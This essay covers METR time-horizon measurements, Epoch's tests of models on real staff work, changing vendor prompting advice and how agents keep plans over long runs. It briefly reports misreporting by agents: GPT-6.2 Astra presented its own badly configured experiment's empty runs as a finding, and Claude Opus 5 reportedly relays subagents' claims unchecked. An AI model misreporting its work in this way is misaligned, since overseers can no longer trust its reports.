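The rows aren't strictly comparable, because METR has changed both its tasks and its calculations. The figure for GPT-5 dates from 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the same model at 3 hours 34 minutes. In March, METR found that its fitting program had been penalising steep slopes, which made the curves too flat and the 50% horizons of strong models too high. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Gaps of that size between two models therefore mean little, but these changes are far too small to explain the growth from seconds to days.

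Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast already looked much too conservative, although the interval for the new model's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

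By then METR was running out of hard tasks. None of its tasks took a person more than 30 hours. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the tasks can't show whether a model that passes nearly all of them has a horizon of 20 hours or 200.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It covers publicly available models and focuses on skills that matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. The estimate of one working week for GPT-6 Astra comes from this update, through a report in The Information that Faisal cites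 in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). If a working week is 40 hours, that estimate is at the top of Cotra's range.

Faisal also puts the new doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would make horizons grow tenfold if it held for a year. In January, METR had measured a similar doubling time for models released since 2023, 131 days, or a little over four months. The speed-up from the original seven months therefore began well before the latest models.

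### How firm the numbers are

The growth rate has proved more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the human times in several ways, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. This makes sense because an error that doubles every task's estimated length also doubles every horizon, which does not change the growth rate.

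The horizons changed much more. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out people who gave up and would have needed longer. Accounting for their attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. An error as large as the usual difference between experts would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

An error that grows with task length could also change the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and true growth would presumably be faster than the chart shows.

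Some of METR's own checks suggest that its time horizons for the leading models may be too long. In its March analysis, METR estimated that the time one person takes on a task falls within about a factor of three of the task's true length 80% of the time, and that researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four equally often. With errors this large, the tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by around 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

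The same analysis shows that occasional failures on trivial tasks can make a model look better at very long ones. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can fit a failure on an easy task only by becoming flatter overall, and a flatter curve takes longer to drop to 50%. Without those failures the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to more than two hours.

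A handful of tasks can affect a long horizon just as much. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks in which the agent must improve a program's performance. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate.

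Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for models as they get longer for people. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, longer tasks were mostly harder, but difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was near the bottom of this range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above it, so some of the growth between them probably took less improvement than the chart suggests. Growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't have come from that range.

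The shortage of long tasks is the hardest problem to fix. In January, 31 of METR's tasks took eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. In the original study, people ran out of time after eight hours, and paying professionals to spend a week on each attempt would be very expensive. METR has responded by adding longer tasks, which let it tell strong models apart. But if most of their lengths are also estimates, "a working week" could easily be three days or two weeks.

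### Work that a program can't grade

METR built its main set from tasks with clear success criteria that a program can check. These are also the easiest tasks for developers to train models on with reinforcement learning, which requires a checker too. Choosing a promising research question is harder to check, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

In the November update, METR therefore included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, the models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

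But models have improved at designing tests. METR rated their designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with Faisal's report that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. It fits more easily with the finding that no design was useful, since a researcher may consider a design barely competent and still have no reason to run it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish.

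Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied the same question by giving models its own employees' work. Its researcher Anson Ho first tried this in February, and the models failed every task. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) published a larger version, *We tried to automate Epoch*, which covered five kinds of regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background, use tools and deliver something a colleague could use. Graders then scored the results against a rubric, which listed the requirements they would expect an employee's work to meet.

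Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score across the five kinds of work, at 65% each. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to that point, because they may have met the easier requirements. If an employee had submitted any of the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for changes.

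The models did better at clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis than at work that required judgement. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, whereas an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what those models could do.

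That second error is a failure to revise a plan. GPT-6 Astra designed an experiment, carried it out and wrote it up, but didn't check its own settings when more than a fifth of the runs came back empty. An automatic test might have passed the work, because the program ran and the report contained results.

In November, Epoch tested the next generation of models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered those two models and four others. None of the six met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

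The standard is demanding, and Epoch's choice of tasks makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. The October test included making basic charts until Epoch found that Fable 5.1 usually got them right on the first try, so it removed the task and partly automated that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score on the rest could stay at 65% for years while models take over more of the work. The number of tasks Epoch has handed over may be a better measure of progress than the average score.

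OpenAI reported in November that its models also do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap was larger when the comparison used the best model available on 1 September, which had an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, implying an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes on real work at OpenAI.

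Naam is right that an extrapolated horizon is a poor forecast of what an agent will do in an office. But the ratios exaggerate the difference in ability. The 26.7 hours come from converting scores on Epoch's index into METR's units, so METR never measured them. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with length. Suppose one request in five is impossible because it is too vague, or because the agent lacks access to a file it needs. Then the agent can never do better than 80%, even on tasks that take a minute, and its 80% horizon shrinks to almost nothing. (Naam discusses impossible tasks as one of the critics' replies.)

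Part of the gap comes from how people judge the work. In a follow-up study, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. A colleague might still reject code that passes every test, for example because others couldn't maintain it.

### Who can use a 50% success rate

The discussion around *Misplaced panic over AI progress* includes the complaint that a 50% success rate is a low bar. An agent that finishes a 16-hour task half the time is very valuable to a developer who checks every result and can throw away the failures. But a company that sends the results directly to customers may need a success rate between 95% and 99.9%, which would make the same agent useless to it.

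METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so horizons at higher success rates should be growing similarly too. This is a reasonable answer about growth, but it doesn't address the difference in length. In the example with Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, so agents would reach a given length at 80% about a year after reaching it at 50%. By the same arithmetic, they would reach it at 95% about two years after reaching it at 50%. Both estimates assume that the slope of the curve doesn't change, and the one for 95% also relies on the part of the curve that METR trusts least.

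METR largely accepts another common objection, that its tasks are unusually clean. Each task includes everything a newcomer needs, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations, knowledge of the existing code and working with other people. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or outside contractor could do in two hours, but someone who already knew the project might need far less time. In the original study, agents also did worse on messier tasks.

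A 40-hour horizon means roughly that an agent has an even chance of finishing a well-described, self-contained programming job that would take a capable person new to the project a week, provided that a test can check whether the job is done. A manager deciding what to delegate therefore shouldn't conclude from it that an agent can replace a colleague for a week.

### Better planning, or more knowledge

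METR's definition of a long task gives some reason to think that an agent with a longer horizon is better at planning. If each repair to a system reveals a new problem, an agent can't finish by following a fixed routine, the way GPT-5 could with its 1,729 steps for the lift. It has to decide what to try next, remember what has failed and change direction. An agent no better at this than GPT-4 would be unlikely to finish a task that takes an expert a week, however much it knew.

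But the time a person takes also includes reading, typing and looking things up. Suppose an engineer needs six hours to connect two programs and spends five of them learning how an unfamiliar library works. A model that already knows the library from its training has only the last hour's work to do. METR would count this as success on a six-hour task, although the plan may have been short and obvious. METR gives a similar explanation for why agents are fast, saying that they often write code in one go where a person would work through several versions, and that they need to look up less.

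Results from different fields also suggest that general planning skill can't be the whole explanation. METR found similar exponential growth in several domains, but the horizons differed greatly between them, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A general improvement in planning should help in every field, so the large differences probably have more to do with what the models know, which tools they can use and where developers have been able to train them with automatic checks.

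An agent's tools and harness also affect how long a task it can finish. When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to the widely used Inspect, its estimate for OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes. The drop in o3's scores was small but statistically significant, which suggests that the old harness had suited the model slightly better.

Some tasks also let an agent replace foresight with trial and error. Opus 4.6 did especially well on the RE-Bench tasks, where the agent tries to improve a measurable result, and it always succeeded at one that Opus 4.5 had never succeeded at. An agent that can measure each change can keep the ones that help and undo the others. This takes persistence and a willingness to revise, but much less foresight than a task where a bad early choice shows up only at the end.

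Testing a model without written reasoning removes one of these contributions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a 50% horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes when GPT-6 Astra answers without writing out its reasoning. A 40-hour working week is 60 to 160 times as long, but that ratio doesn't measure the effect of written reasoning alone, because the tests used different tasks and METR's agents also had tools and could see the results of their actions. The horizon without written reasoning is still surprisingly long, since the researchers had earlier forecast that such horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra did particularly well on puzzles that need several dependent steps, so it can do far more reasoning without writing it down than the small models that chose a rhyme a few words ahead.

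## From prescribed steps to stated results in prompts

In 2023, two free programs called AutoGPT and BabyAGI let users give GPT-4 goals that would take a person weeks, although it could finish only tasks that take a person a few minutes. Fortune (2023) wrote that BabyAGI could plan and run a campaign to attract Twitter followers, or create and run a content marketing business. Users stated a result and left the steps to the model, as companies now recommend. This approach mostly failed because GPT-4 couldn't yet do the planning it required.

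### Goals before the ability to reach them

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. Users gave the agent a name, a role and an objective, and could add up to five smaller goals. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) explains that AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a loop. The first prompt contained the goal, such as a seven-day meal plan, and asked for a to-do list. The program then had GPT-4 work on one item at a time.

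Most of the lists were reasonable, but when carrying them out, GPT-4 would make a small mistake and fail to correct it, and its later steps would become more and more confused. One early reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept changing the first task instead of going on to the second. AutoGPT could repeat the same subtask endlessly, and each repetition required another paid call to GPT-4. By the end of 2023, most people had stopped using both programs.

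Understanding AI compares these failures to an experiment that Stephane Ross ran around 2009 as a graduate student. Ross trained a network to drive in a racing game by copying a human player. The player rarely left the middle of the track, so the recordings contained few examples of getting back to it. The network would drive well for a few seconds, drift slightly, and then make a worse mistake because it was in an unfamiliar position. It improved quickly once Ross let it drive and recorded the right correction for each of its errors. GPT-4 had learned mostly by imitating text, so it had little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning gives a model that practice without a human teacher.

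*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested AutoGPT on questions that are simple for people but take several steps. One question is how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a government website. People got 92% of the questions right. The easiest questions take no more than about five steps, and those at the middle level take roughly five to ten. *Eliza* (2025), a paper about a later agent program, lists the scores at each level.

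| | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.7% | 1.9% | 0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 15.1% | 0.6% | 0% |

If these scores come from the 300 questions whose answers the researchers kept private, AutoGPT solved 14 of the easiest questions, while GPT-4 solved 9. AutoGPT solved one of the medium-difficulty questions, and GPT-4 solved 3. AutoGPT's loop made little difference either way. GPT-4 did better when a person chose its tools for each question, solving up to about 30% of the easiest ones, but that person was doing part of the planning. Mialon and colleagues called AutoGPT's results disappointing, though they thought its settings might be part of the reason.

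*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an agent running Claude Opus 4 answered 64.8% of GAIA's 165 public questions. Some of that gain may come from memorization, since the answers had been online since 2023. The experience of StackBlitz, a software company, is a clearer sign that the models had been the obstacle. In early 2024 it tried to build a product that turns a single prompt into a working app, but the models' code wasn't accurate enough. It built the product, Bolt.new, after a new generation of models came out in the middle of that year.

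### OpenAI's advice from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6.2

GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, wasn't a reasoning model. The *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* contains the prompt that got the model's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real open-source programs. The prompt states the goal of fixing the fault, then prescribes eight steps: understand the problem, investigate the code, write a plan, make small changes, debug, test often, repeat until the tests pass, and review the result. Most of the steps have detailed instructions, such as adding print statements to see what the program is doing.

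OpenAI also recommended reminding any agent to keep going until the problem is solved, look things up instead of guessing, and plan before each use of a tool. It reported that the three reminders together raised its internal score by close to 20%, and that asking for an explicit plan raised it by 4%. It gave no separate figure for the eight steps, so even then there was no published evidence that they helped.

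Around the same time, OpenAI gave nearly the opposite advice for its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. It told developers to keep prompts simple, be very specific about the end goal, and encourage the model to keep working until the result met their success criteria. It warned that telling these models to "think step by step" might not help and could sometimes make them perform worse. OpenAI was selling both kinds of model at once, so the advice differed more because the models worked differently than because prompting habits had changed.

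GPT-5, released in August 2025, had the same division within a single model. Developers could choose how much it reasoned, and at the lowest setting OpenAI recommended prompts similar to those for GPT-4.1. OpenAI explained that asking for a plan mattered more at this setting because the model had fewer reasoning tokens to plan with. Developers could also decide how much freedom to give the model. One sample prompt limited it to two tool calls, while another told it never to stop because of uncertainty, but to make a reasonable assumption and report it afterwards.

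Cursor, which makes a code editor, found that some instructions written for earlier models were counterproductive with GPT-5. One told the model to be thorough and get the full picture before replying. GPT-5 did this without being told, and on small tasks the instruction made it search repeatedly for things it already knew. Cursor softened the wording and reported that the model then made better decisions about when to search.

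In April 2026, OpenAI made results-first prompts its general advice. In its guide to GPT-5.5, it explained that older prompts often specified the process in too much detail because earlier models needed help staying on track. With the new model, those instructions could add noise, narrow the search for a solution and make answers mechanical. OpenAI's *Model guidance* recommends starting again from the smallest prompt that works, and leaving out step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters".

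| Model | Advice about steps | Advice about continuing alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Sample prompt with eight steps | Keep going until the problem is solved |
| o3 and o4-mini (2025) | Give a specific end goal and don't ask for step-by-step thinking | Keep working until the result meets the criteria |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Ask for a plan, mainly at the lowest reasoning setting | Choose between tight limits and full persistence |
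| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | State the outcome and give steps only if the path matters | Say when to stop |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Don't prescribe every step | Say what needs approval |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | State the outcome | Keep going, except in listed cases |

The last column doesn't show a steady trend. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 as proactive and persistent, and mainly advised developers on how to restrain it. The earlier problem returned with GPT-6.2 Astra, the stronger of the two GPT-6.2 models, which might suggest a next step and wait for permission. So OpenAI offered developers text instructing the model to favour action and "persist until you've completed the task", much like the reminder for GPT-4.1 nineteen months earlier.

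A model's ability to plan a step seems to be separate from its willingness to take that step without permission. Better reasoning has made it less necessary to list the steps, but whether a model stops to ask depends on how its developer has balanced initiative against caution, and that balance can change with each release. Developers of agents have also made setting a goal a feature of the product instead of part of the prompt. For example, OpenAI's *Cookbook* lists a guide to setting goals in Codex, the company's coding agent.

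### Anthropic's similar change

Anthropic used to recommend numbered steps in prompts. In an example from its *Provide detailed context and instructions*, the user wants teaching material based on a book chapter. The prompt tells the model to summarise the key concepts, turn each into a 30-minute lesson plan, and then design homework. Anthropic said that numbering the steps helps people write in more detail and makes the model more likely to do the task to their standards.

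Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, now advises developers to prefer general instructions to prescriptive steps when they want good reasoning. According to Anthropic, asking a model to think thoroughly often works better than a plan written by hand, because the model's reasoning frequently goes beyond what a person would prescribe. The guide still recommends numbered steps when their order matters or when the model must not skip any, similar to OpenAI's exception for cases where the path matters.

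Anthropic also encourages users to give reasons. Instead of forbidding the model to use an ellipsis, a user can explain that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce one. Given this reason, the model can also avoid tables and emoji, which a rule against ellipses wouldn't cover. A user who leaves the steps to the model can't foresee every case, and an explanation covers the ones the user missed.

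Anthropic has followed its own advice. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed more than 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

### A procedural prompt rewritten

Suppose a delivery company wants to know why its trucks are arriving late. A manager might write:

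```
1. Open the October delivery spreadsheet.
2. Keep only the Paris–London deliveries and sort them by delay.
3. Read the drivers' notes for the ten longest delays.
4. Write a paragraph on the cause of each.
5. Email the report to the depot managers.
```

A goal-directed version could look like this:

```
Result: Explain why Paris–London deliveries ran late in October, and recommend
the change that would save the most hours.

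Context: The operations director will use this on Thursday to decide whether to change departure times. The October folder has the delivery records, the drivers' notes and the ferry timetable.

Constraints: Use only the files in that folder. Do not name any drivers. Keep
the report to two pages.

The report is successful if it covers every delivery more than 30 minutes late and the hours lost to each cause, plus any unexplained hours, add up to the total.

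Evidence: For each cause, give the number of deliveries and the records that
show it. Mark anything you have inferred.

A prompt can specify which actions need the user's approval. For example, it can allow the model to read and analyse the files and save a draft, but require it to ask before changing the original records or sending the report to anyone.

A user can tell the model when to ask questions and when to proceed on its own. For example, if two records disagree about an arrival time, the model should use the depot's, note the disagreement and continue, but it should ask the user if whole days are missing.

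When to stop: Stop when the report meets the criteria. If you cannot find the
cause of some delays, list them as unexplained.
```

The result replaces the third and fourth steps, which contain a guess about where the answer lies. Suppose a storm delayed ten trucks by five hours each, while a morning queue at customs delayed another 90 trucks by 45 minutes each. The storm caused 50 hours of delay and the queue caused 67.5. A model that followed the steps would write ten paragraphs about the storm and never mention the queue. The goal-directed prompt lets the model group all the delays by cause, which works better here, though the manager couldn't have known that in advance.

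The context explains what the report is for. Without it, the model might recommend a new ferry operator, which wouldn't help a director who is choosing departure times. Anthropic compares its model to a brilliant new employee who doesn't know how the company works. It suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, because whatever confuses the colleague will probably confuse the model too.

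Constraints apply whatever route the model takes. The original prompt didn't need to forbid outside data, because none of its steps used any. Without those steps, the manager has to state limits that they implied. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends using words such as "always" and "never" only for rules without exceptions. It suggests describing how to decide matters of judgement, such as whether to search again.

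The model can check its work against the success criteria. Under the original prompt, the job was finished once the email was sent, however poor the report was. The new criteria include a sum that must be correct, so the model can find missing deliveries by itself. The criteria must also describe what the manager wants, because a model may meet a poor criterion and still produce a useless report.

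Asking for evidence helps the manager check the result. A reader knows roughly where each statement came from if the model followed prescribed steps, but a model that chose its own steps needs to show which records support each conclusion. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* has a similar example, a request to review a plan for moving a database. For each risk, the model must cite the relevant step of the plan, estimate the impact and likelihood, and recommend a remedy.

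The line about asking keeps the model from stopping over small uncertainties. OpenAI suggests letting GPT-6.2 make reasonable assumptions that are easy to reverse, as long as it reports them. It should stop to ask only if the scope of the task changes significantly, it can't continue, the user has a decision to make, or the next action is destructive or irreversible. A choice between two recorded arrival times is easy to reverse, but a missing week of records could make the whole conclusion wrong, so the model should ask about it.

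The last line keeps the agent from stopping too early or never stopping. OpenAI warns in its guidance for GPT-5.5 that more reasoning can make results worse when the stopping criteria are weak, because the model overthinks and runs unnecessary searches. An agent could spend hours searching for the cause of a delay if no cause was recorded, but the last line lets it list the delay as unexplained and finish.

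The new prompt is several times as long as the old one. Stating a result takes fewer words than listing the steps only if the model can work out the purpose, the limits and the standard. For a simple request it often can, and the first line might be enough. The other lines are worth writing when a wrong guess would cause serious problems.

### Approval boundaries

A list of steps also limits what the model is permitted to do. A manager who writes "Email the report to the depot managers" authorises that email and no others. A stated result sets no such limit, because the model could take many different actions to reach it. An approval boundary restores the limit by specifying which actions the model may take alone and which need a person's consent.

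Under OpenAI's sample policy for GPT-5.6, a model asked for an explanation, review, diagnosis or plan should read the relevant material and report without changing anything. If asked to build or fix something, it may make the changes and run harmless tests without requesting permission. It needs confirmation before it writes to outside systems, destroys or buys anything, or greatly expands the task. OpenAI recommends stating each rule only once, because repeating "ask first" can make the model request approval for actions that are safe and expected.

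Most of these boundaries depend on how hard an action is to undo. In its guide to GPT-5, OpenAI recommended that a shopping agent check with the user about even small doubts before paying, but almost never before searching. Making actions easier to undo can therefore give an agent more freedom. Cursor shows the model's edits as proposals, and it told GPT-5 that the user can reject them. It could therefore instruct the model to attempt a plan right away instead of asking whether to go ahead.

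A boundary in a prompt is only an instruction. For agents that handle money, Anthropic recommends text that tells Claude never to release a payment itself, even if a person says they have checked and approved it. Anthropic points out that this text doesn't enforce anything, so a person should also approve every use of a tool that can move money. A safer design gives the agent a tool that can only queue payments for somebody else to release. The harness then enforces the limit even if the model misunderstands the prompt.

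### What the published results can show

The best-known figures in favour of shorter prompts come from OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6. In a sample of its internal coding-agent tests, shorter standing instructions raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut total tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI cautions that these ranges are only a rough indication and that results will vary.

OpenAI presents these figures as support for removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions. They don't compare goals with steps, since someone could make all those cuts and still keep a numbered procedure. Some of the saving in tokens is also automatic, because an agent's standing instructions go into the model's input again at every call. Cutting 5,000 tokens of instructions saves 200,000 tokens over a run of 40 calls, even if the model works exactly as before.

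Anthropic's 80% cut is similarly limited as evidence. It shows that newer models didn't need most of the old text to do well on those coding tests, which is a good reason to delete it, but "no measurable loss" doesn't show that the model does better when it chooses its own steps. Cursor's experience is more relevant, since removing pressure to be thorough changed how GPT-5 worked, but OpenAI reports it without any scores.

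The guides' examples also make stated results and prescribed steps look easier to compare than they are. In its GPT-5.5 guide, OpenAI contrasts two prompts for a customer service agent. It recommends asking the agent to resolve the customer's issue, specifying which data to base the decision on, and listing what the answer must include. It discourages telling the model to inspect A, inspect B, compare every field, think of every exception, choose a tool, use it and explain everything. The recommended prompt contains far more useful information, so it would probably do better even if prescribing steps did no harm.

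The phrase "think step by step" asks a model to write out its reasoning but lets it choose the steps, so research on the phrase answers a narrower question than whether prompts should prescribe steps. The phrase helped most of the older models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested, but none of those had been trained to reason. OpenAI warns that it can hurt the performance of models with that training, but gives no figures.

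The Apple study of the Tower of Hanoi came closer to a direct test, because adding the algorithm to the prompt changed only the procedure, not the goal. Adding it didn't help, but the models probably knew the method already, so the result is weak evidence about tasks where a person knows a better method than the model.

None of this settles whether stating the result works better than prescribing the steps. A fair experiment would give the same reasoning model the same context, constraints and success criteria, and add a competent procedure to half of the prompts. It would also include tasks where the procedure is slightly wrong, like the manager's ten longest delays, because real procedures often are. The vendors' advice still has some value because they see a great deal of use and have a commercial interest in their models doing well. But it is expert opinion from companies that also benefit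 when customers trust their models with more of the work.

### When to prescribe the steps

Sometimes the procedure is part of the result. OpenAI's GPT-5 guide includes the instructions for a shop's customer service agent, which must confirm the customer's identity at the start of every conversation, even if the customer has already provided a user ID. Before it changes an order, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. If the agent skipped the identity check but refunded the right person, the database would look the same, and checking the refund wouldn't reveal the omission. The prompt therefore has to require the identity check itself. The same is true of many legal and medical procedures, where an organisation must be able to show how it reached a decision.

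Some steps also prevent problems that a model can't foresee. In the same shop, the tool for exchanging items works only once per order. An agent that exchanged a shirt and then learned that the customer also wanted different shoes couldn't exchange them, so the instructions require it to list every item the customer wants to exchange before using the tool. A capable model could plan around this limit if it knew about it, so stating the limit may work as well as prescribing the order, although an agent that makes thousands of exchanges a day is probably safer with both.

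Weaker models gain more from being given a procedure. When GPT-4.1-mini solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, each call had the whole strategy in its prompt. Without it, a small model would have had to find the strategy again at every move. A company can save money by having an expensive model work out how to do a task, writing down the method that succeeds, and giving it to a cheap model to repeat. In its GPT-4.1 guide, OpenAI recommended that developers write a strategy into the prompt if they saw it work well.

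Fixed steps make results easier to compare. If the delivery company wants the same report every month, the model shouldn't count delays from the planned departure in October and from the planned arrival in November. The manager could set the definitions and leave the rest to the model, or have the harness run each stage as a separate call. Anthropic still recommends separate calls when a developer needs to inspect intermediate results or enforce a particular order.

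The rules in a long procedure can conflict. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that schedules medical appointments. It must not book anything without the patient's recorded consent, but it must also give urgent patients the earliest slot without contacting them. OpenAI found that GPT-5 wasted reasoning tokens trying to reconcile such rules, where an earlier model might have picked one at random. Going from 20 rules to 40 raises the number of pairs that could conflict from 190 to 780. People who add a rule after every failure rarely check it against all the others.

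Writing a detailed specification first falls between prescribing steps and stating only a goal. The specification can describe the result very precisely, including what should happen when something fails, and still leave the order of work to the model. For engineering tasks, OpenAI suggests having GPT-5.5 write an implementation plan that shows where it will meet each requirement, which files are involved, how to test the work and which questions are still open. The user can then correct the plan before the model changes anything, without having to think of the steps.

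But a specification can include only what somebody already knows. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* calls gaps in this knowledge "unknowns" and describes Fable as the first model whose work was limited mainly by the author's ability to clear them up. Even with planning, some appeared only deep in the work, and a few showed that the problem needed a different solution. An agent that finds such a gap three hours into a task has to decide whether to guess, change the plan or ask.

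## How an agent pursues a goal over a long run

Suppose a delivery company's booking program handles dates with an old library, a package of ready-made code that its developers have abandoned. The company asks an agent to move the program to a new library, with all 300 tests passing. The agent works towards this goal in a loop:

```
read the goal, the files and any earlier notes
draft a plan
repeat:
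    choose the next action
    run it with a tool
    observe the result and add it to the notes
    revise the plan if the result doesn't fit
    if the work looks finished:
        check it against the goal
        if the goal holds: stop and report
    if the budget has run out: stop and report what is left
```

The core of this loop comes from ReAct, a method Yao and colleagues published in 2022. The model repeatedly wrote a thought, took an action and observed the result, so each new thought could take the latest result into account.

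In the date example, the agent finds 40 files that use the old library. It plans to convert them one at a time and run the tests after each. The first three files pass, but the fourth makes 12 tests fail. The old library counts months from 0 and the new one from 1, so February bookings now appear in January. The agent revises its plan to first look for every place where the program stores a month as a number, including in the three files it has already converted, before converting any more.

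Eventually all 300 tests pass. The agent searches for the old library once more and finds it in an untested script that prints the yearly accounts. If it had checked only the tests, it would have stopped with the job unfinished.

### Keeping the plan when the context window fills up

A language model keeps no record of earlier steps, so the harness resends the conversation at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the conversation reaches 200,000 tokens after 200 steps. Long jobs can outgrow any context window, and the agent then needs another way to keep its plan.

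The simplest way is to write the plan in a file. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) gives Codex detailed rules for such files. The agent has to keep the plan up to date and complete enough that a beginner with no other information could carry on from it. Four sections are compulsory: progress, surprises, decisions and outcomes. For the date example, part of the file might read:

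```
Progress
[x] Convert bookings.py (24 tests pass)
[ ] Recheck the first three files for month numbers
[ ] Convert invoices.py

Surprises
The old library counts months from 0, the new one from 1.

Decisions
Find all stored month numbers before converting more files.
Reason: the tests missed this error in three files.
```

OpenAI reports that a very similar set of rules let Codex work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. The finished plan must include exact commands and the files to edit, so it resembles a procedural prompt, but the model writes the plan itself and can change it when something unexpected happens.

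Choi (2026), in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, describes a longer test at OpenAI. Codex built a design tool from an empty folder in about 25 hours, using 13 million tokens and writing 30,000 lines of code. Choi had it work from four files: a specification, a plan divided into milestones, instructions for carrying out the plan, and a record of progress and decisions. If a check failed at a milestone, Codex had to fix the fault before continuing. Choi credits the files with preventing drift, which is plausible, but there was no second run without them for comparison.

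Another solution is compaction, in which the system replaces a long conversation with a summary and the agent continues from there. OpenAI says Codex can do this repeatedly during one task. The summary may leave out a detail that matters later. For example, it might record that the agent had solved the month problem but omit the three files it still had to recheck. An agent that keeps a plan file can look them up there.

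The harness can also keep the model's reasoning from one turn to the next, so the model doesn't have to work out the same things again. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games. With retained reasoning and compaction, the same model scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI turned on both features together, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

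Subagents save space by dividing the work. The main agent gives each subagent part of the goal, such as converting ten of the 40 files, and gets back a result instead of the full record of how the subagent reached it, which makes mistakes harder to notice. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 may pass on what subagents say without verifying it.

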